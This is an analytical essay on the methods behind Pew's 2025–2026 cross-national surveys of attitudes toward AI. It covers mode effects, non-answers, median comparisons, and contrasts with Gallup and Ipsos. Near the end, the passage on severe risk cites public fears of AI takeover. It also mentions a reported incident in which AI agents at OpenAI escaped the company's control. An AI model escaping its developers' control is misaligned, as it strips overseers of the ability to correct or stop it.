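The best way to measure a mode effect is to assign people in one country at random to a phone or a face-to-face interview and ask them the same questions. Pew has come close to this in Hungary and Poland, where it ran separate phone and face-to-face surveys in 2024. It also ran phone and panel surveys in Australia in 2020 and 2021.

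As far as the published trends show, none of these surveys included questions about AI in both modes, but they repeated two of Pew's regular questions. These were whether people had a favorable opinion of the United States (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire* on America's image, 2026) and whether their own country's economy was in good shape (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire* on economic conditions, 2026).

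| Country and year | Question | Phone | Other mode | Phone minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2024 | US favorable | 62% | 52% (face to face) | +10 |
| Poland, 2024 | US favorable | 77% | 86% (face to face) | −9 |
| Hungary, 2024 | Economy good | 35% | 41% (face to face) | −6 |
| Poland, 2024 | Economy good | 53% | 53% (face to face) | 0 |
| Australia, 2021 | US favorable | 49% | 47% (panel) | +2 |
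| Australia, 2021 | Economy good | 74% | 69% (panel) | +5 |
| Australia, 2020 | US favorable | 32% | 30% (panel) | +2 |
| Australia, 2020 | Economy good | 37% | 28% (panel) | +9 |

The differences on America's image in Hungary and Poland are larger than sampling error would normally produce, but they are in opposite directions. Pew therefore can't just add or subtract a few points to make countries surveyed by phone comparable with those surveyed face-to-face. The size of the difference also depends on the question, as the two Polish results show.

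Hungarians were also more critical of the economy by phone, with 29% calling it "very bad", compared with 15% face to face. This fits the idea that people soften their criticism in front of an interviewer, though in Poland the difference was only three points.

Some of these differences may not be mode effects. Pew's Hungarian and Polish phone surveys date from February and the face-to-face ones from the spring, so opinion could have changed in between. The surveys also used different sampling methods. *Responding as expected*, a study of Hungarian surveys, points out that the interview method can affect who takes part as well as how they answer. These two effects are hard to separate unless respondents are randomly assigned to a method.

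Pew keeps the modes apart when it reports trends. It published the face-to-face results in 2024, but once it had switched to phone interviews, it used the 2024 phone results as the baseline, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Image Declines in Many Nations Amid Low Confidence in Trump*. The choice of baseline can change both the size and the direction of a trend. In Hungary, 60% viewed the United States favorably in the 2025 phone survey, eight points more than in the 2024 face-to-face survey but two points fewer than in the 2024 phone survey. In Poland, favorable views fell by 31 points between 2024 and 2025 if the modes are mixed, and by 22 points if only phone results are compared.

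### Modes in 2026

Outside the United States, the spring 2026 survey covered 42,151 people in 36 countries (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew again used phone, face-to-face and online interviews, and chose the mode for each country rather than assigning it at random. It still interviewed people by phone in Hungary, Poland, Italy and Greece, and mainly online in Australia.

Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026) reports that interviewers visited homes in those two countries, and Pew's *Methodology* reports the same for Israel and for the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pakistan and the West Bank and East Jerusalem were not in the 2025 AI survey. Both have low or middling incomes, so interviewing people there face to face continues the overlap between lower incomes and in-person interviews.

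Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert devote a chapter of the 2026 AI report to the finding that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. That may well be true, but the overlap between income and interview mode makes it hard to tell how much of the difference is real. Pew could test this in a middle-income country where nearly everyone has a phone, such as Brazil, by randomly assigning half of a sample to phone interviews and half to in-person ones. If Brazilians expressed about as much concern by phone as in person, mode would be a less likely explanation for the gap between rich and poorer countries.

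## Comparing countries and years, and what the answers say about AI risk

### People who gave no answer

In 2025, 26% of Indian adults gave no answer when interviewers asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel (Q31). The figure was 20% in Turkey and Nigeria, and 1% in South Korea. Pew's percentages are shares of all adults, including those who didn't answer, so a high share of non-answers lowers a country's figures for concern, excitement and mixed feelings.

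The level of concern among people who answered is the share who were mainly concerned divided by the share who answered. For India that is 19 ÷ 74, or 26%. The table shows the same calculation for six other countries, using Pew Research Center's 2025 topline.

| Country | No answer | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, those who answered | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 26% | 19% | 26% | 19–45% |
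| Turkey | 20% | 26% | 33% | 26–46% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 30% | 24–44% |
| Israel | 16% | 21% | 25% | 21–37% |
| Sweden | 2% | 31% | 32% | 31–33% |
| Germany | 1% | 29% | 29% | 29–30% |
| South Korea | 1% | 16% | 16% | 16–17% |

Among all adults, Turks seem less concerned than Swedes, by 26% to 31%. Among those who answered, the two countries are about level.

This calculation assumes that the people who didn't answer would have divided the same way as those who did, which may be wrong. Poushter and colleagues note that in India and Turkey, adults aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to say how much they had heard about AI. If older people were also less likely to answer the question about feelings, and if they worry more than the young, as they do in most of the countries, then 26% and 33% are slightly too low. But some people who didn't answer probably have no feelings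 about AI, so they have no missing answer to estimate.

The last column of the table gives a range that doesn't rely on this assumption. The lower figure is the level of concern if nobody who skipped the question was mainly concerned, and the upper figure is the level if they all were. India's true level of concern could be close to South Korea's or as high as Canada's, which was 45%.

The Economics Observatory, a British website about economic research, put South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria at the opposite end of the spectrum from the skeptical United States. Three of those four are among the countries with the most non-answers. They stay below the median after the correction, but by less. Non-answers matter a good deal for a few countries but have very little effect on the overall results. The 25-country median is still 34%, and the gap between the medians for high-income and middle-income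 countries narrows only from five points to about four.

### Opinions from people who had not heard of AI

In India, 14% had heard a lot about AI and 32% had heard a little, 46% in all, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it. Even if everyone who had heard of AI trusted India to regulate it, at least 43% of those surveyed trusted India to do so but had not said they knew of AI before the interview.

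Some of these people may have heard of AI, since 19% of Indians did not answer the question about what they had heard. If that entire 19% had heard of AI, the minimum would fall to 24 points, still about a quarter of Indian adults.

The calculation only works if interviewers asked everyone both questions. If they had asked the trust question only of people who knew of AI, the 89% would be a share of that smaller group. The topline shows no such filter, and Poushter and colleagues describe the 89% as a share of adults in India, so interviewers seem to have asked everyone both questions.

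By the same subtraction, at least 20% of people in Indonesia trusted their country to regulate AI without having heard of AI before (74% expressed trust, but only 54% had heard of it). In Kenya, the figure is at least 6%. The subtraction gives no minimum for Germany, where 96% had heard of AI. Non-attitudes are therefore mainly a problem in the poorer countries, and a comparison of trust in India (89%) with trust in Germany (70%) partly compares people who have just learned what AI is with people who have been reading about it for years.

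These answers may still reflect real opinions. A woman who has never heard of AI can listen to the interviewer's definition and reasonably think her government would handle it well, because she thinks it handles other things well. The Indian results also suggest that people weren't just agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out, since 89% trusted India, 64% the United States, 44% the EU and 27% China.

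People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI is linked to their general opinion of that power, which supports this reply. In Indonesia and South Africa, where people view China more favorably than the United States, more people also trust China than the United States to regulate AI (64% against 54% in Indonesia, and 57% against 50% in South Africa).

The 89% is decent evidence that an Indian law on AI would start with public goodwill, but not that Indians have considered their government's AI policy and approve of it. Pew could separate goodwill from considered approval by publishing the trust results for people who had heard at least a little about AI next to the results for everyone.

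### From 2025 to 2026

The median share of people more concerned than excited was 34% across 25 countries in 2025 and, as TechSpot reported, 37% across 37 countries in 2026. The difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because the two medians cover different numbers of countries.

All 25 countries from 2025 are also in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), a topline on economic conditions from the same wave of interviews. The 12 additions are Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, the West Bank and East Jerusalem, Ghana, Chile, Colombia and Peru.

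Adding countries can move a median even if nobody changes their mind. With 37 countries, the median is the nineteenth figure in order. If the 25 original countries had the same results in 2026 as in 2025, the 12 new ones could still move the median to anywhere from 29% to 39%. It would fall to 29% if concern were below that level in all the new countries, and rise to 39% if it were above that level in all of them. The reported 37% is within that range.

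Ten of the 12 new countries are middle-income, and concern was somewhat lower in such countries in 2025. Adding the new countries may therefore have lowered the median, in which case concern in the original 25 rose by more than three points. This is only a guess until someone compares the same countries in both years.

For each of the 25 countries, readers can subtract the 2025 figure from the 2026 figure and check whether the change is larger than its margin of error. They can then count how many countries rose or fell by more than their margins, though about one in 25 would do so by chance. The median of the same 25 countries in each year gives a fair summary.

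Changes in the share of people who don't answer can also distort comparisons between years. Pew warns in its 2026 topline that some Indian data from 2023 are not directly comparable with the current survey because the share of non-answers was so different, and it puts those results in a separate table. The same problem could affect the AI results as more Indians hear about AI. If non-answers there fell from 26% to 10% and the remaining answers split in the same proportions as before, measured concern would rise from 19% to 23% even though nobody had become more worried.

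Changes of interview mode are less of a concern here, because all the mode changes Pew lists in the topline took place before the 2025 survey.

Some single-country results are already available. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya, a magyarok fele gondolja* (Horváth, 2026), a news article on Pew's results, reports that the share of people worried about AI rose in Hungary. In the United States, where Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, concern was two points higher than a year earlier, which could easily be sampling error. The rise from 37% in 2021 is much too large to be sampling error. Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert's cautious wording, growing concern "in some places", fits this evidence better than a claim about the whole world.

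### National income and awareness

The correlation of 0.81 between national income and awareness of AI comes from 25 pairs of numbers, one pair per country. Squaring 0.81 gives about 0.66, so a straight line through the points accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in awareness between countries.

The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 25 countries. If they were a random sample of the world's countries, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.91. They aren't, so the interval is only a rough guide, but it is hard to doubt that there is some strong relationship.

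The correlation is between country averages, so it doesn't show that richer people within a country have heard more about AI. Inferring facts about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. Young Greeks are probably not richer than their parents, but 68% of Greek adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. That 48-point gap is wider than the 41-point gap between Japan and Kenya, the most and least aware countries.

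Even so, richer individuals may well know more about AI. Pew found that people with more education had generally heard more about it, and education usually goes with income. That evidence comes from comparing people within each country, and the 0.81 figure doesn't strengthen it.

The correlation also doesn't show why people in rich countries are more aware of AI. These countries have better internet access, more office jobs and more news coverage of technology companies, and any of these could raise awareness.

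The figure also measures awareness, not worry. The 2025 results include exceptions to the Economics Observatory's description of richer countries as "consistently" more pessimistic. South Korea, Israel, Japan, Germany, Sweden and Hungary are all high-income countries, but the share of people who were mainly concerned was below the 25-country median in each. Brazil, a middle-income country, had one of the highest shares.

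### Why Gallup and Ipsos had different headlines

Five days after Pew's 2026 report, Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) concluded that optimism about AI outweighs concern. In June, the polling company Ipsos had found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal across 32 countries. A reader could conclude that the world was worried, hopeful or evenly divided, depending on which headline they read.

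| Survey (2026) | Countries | Who is counted | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 37 | All adults | Mainly excited with mainly concerned | Excitement ahead only in Israel |
| Gallup | 37 | Adults, in some results only those aware of AI | Positive with negative feelings | Positive ahead in 34 countries |
| Ipsos | 32 | Mostly people who are online | Excitement with nervousness | Nearly equal |

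Pew's and Gallup's results appear to contradict each other the most, perhaps partly because Pew offers a middle answer. Comparing people who are mainly excited with people who are mainly concerned leaves out everyone who chose the middle answer. If a question allowed only a positive or a negative answer, those people would have to pick a side.

This can't easily explain the whole difference, though. In a country that matched Pew's 2025 medians, 34% would be mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% both. For positive answers to outnumber negative ones, more than 30 of those 42 points would have to go to the positive side. People with mixed feelings would have to lean strongly towards optimism as a group, which is possible but a lot to assume.

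The subject of the question probably matters too. According to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), majorities of adults who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of the countries where positive feelings led. In 18 countries, majorities expected it to benefit their country. Someone can expect AI to be useful and still feel uneasy about how fast it is spreading, so the same person could give Gallup a positive answer and tell Pew they are more concerned than excited.

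Gallup's restriction to people who know of AI also affects its results. By Pew's measure, 46% of Indian adults had heard of AI in 2025. If 60% of that group expected AI to improve their lives, they would make up only 28% of all Indian adults. Leaving out people who know nothing about AI is a sensible way to avoid non-attitudes, but the results don't describe the whole population.

The two surveys agree more closely about where people are worried. Diego-Rosell notes high levels of worry in Western countries, and Pew found that concern was especially widespread in high-income ones. The surveys cover the same number of countries but not necessarily the same ones, and a survey with more Western countries would tend to find more concern.

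Many of the people who are excited about AI in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) are also nervous about it. In the full survey, an average of 56% of people under 35 were excited and 52% were nervous. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have been both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Pew would place many of these people in its "equally concerned and excited" group, so the two surveys' results largely agree on this point, despite their different forms.

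Ipsos and Pew found different attitudes in Latin America. Ipsos found people there and in Asia more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. Pew's 2025 results were similar for Asia, but in Brazil 48% were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, almost the same as in the United States. Concern was also slightly above the median in Argentina and Mexico.

Differences between the samples may explain much of this. Ipsos does most of these interviews online, so in countries where many people have little or no internet access it reaches a younger, more urban and better educated public. Pew's interviewers in Brazil visited people's homes. Since heavy internet users tend to be more excited about AI, an online sample should make Brazil look more enthusiastic than it is. Ipsos also asks about "products and services using AI", which may make people think of things they have chosen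 to use.

Ipsos has an advantage over Pew because it has asked about AI in many countries every year since 2022. It found a sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, and little change since. Pew's American figures follow a similar pattern, with concern jumping by the summer of 2023 and changing little afterwards. Because the two surveys use different questions and samples, their agreement on the timing is better evidence than either would be alone.

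### Concern about AI and views on severe risk

People who study AI risk often worry about dangers much worse than lost jobs, such as that humans could lose control of very capable AI systems or that someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe like an engineered pandemic. News stories about "AI concern" can give the impression that Pew's surveys measure public opinion on these dangers.

Pew has not published a cross-national AI question about severe risks from either year. Pew states in the 2025 topline that it leaves out some questions for other reports, so one on severe risk could still appear, but the chapters of the 2026 AI report don't suggest that one will.

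Pew's figures for general concern about AI don't show how many people fear that it will escape human control. In 2021, job loss was one of the main reasons Americans gave Pew for their concern about AI. A translator who fears losing her job can be more concerned than excited without ever having thought about AI escaping human control.

The South Korean and American results show that general concern about AI is a poor guide to what people think about jobs. It is unlikely to be a better guide to what they think about catastrophe, which Pew doesn't measure. Low concern in India or Israel therefore doesn't show that people there dismiss severe risks.

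The trust question doesn't help much in judging how dangerous people think AI is. Greeks have little trust in their country to regulate AI, but this could be because they think AI is dangerous, distrust Greek governments generally, or expect bad rules to hold back a useful technology.

Other pollsters have asked more directly. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) published results from an international poll by the research company Public First. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents said scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic funds.

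The poll shows that people outside AI research also fear losing control of AI. It is less informative about how likely they think this is, since someone can fear an AI takeover and still think it very unlikely, as many people do with plane crashes. To measure beliefs about severe risks, a survey would have to ask how likely people think they are, over what period, and how they compare with other dangers. It should also offer "not sure" as an answer, because many people have probably never considered the question.

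Timing is another limitation of Pew's results. Interviews for the 2026 survey ended in mid-May outside the United States and in late June within it. Horváth points out that the interviews abroad took place before the public learned that AI agents at OpenAI had escaped the company's control, and cites an American poll from September in which many people considered AI a real danger to humanity. The next Global Attitudes Survey will be the first to show whether attitudes have changed since the spring.

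### Populations the surveys leave out

Pew did not include China in its surveys of 25 countries in 2025 or 37 in 2026. China has about a sixth of the world's people, and its companies make some of the most capable AI models. Pew asks people elsewhere whether they trust China to regulate AI, but it has no data on whether Chinese adults trust their own government to do so, how they feel about AI or how they expect it to affect jobs.

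Russia, Iran, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Ethiopia are also missing from both years. The 2026 survey added Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more people than the United States, but each counts the same in the median as Singapore or Chile.

Axios' headline *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) goes too far. Americans tied with Italians at 50%, and the comparison covered only 25 of the world's nearly 200 countries. It would be more accurate to say that the United States was among the most concerned of the countries Pew surveyed.
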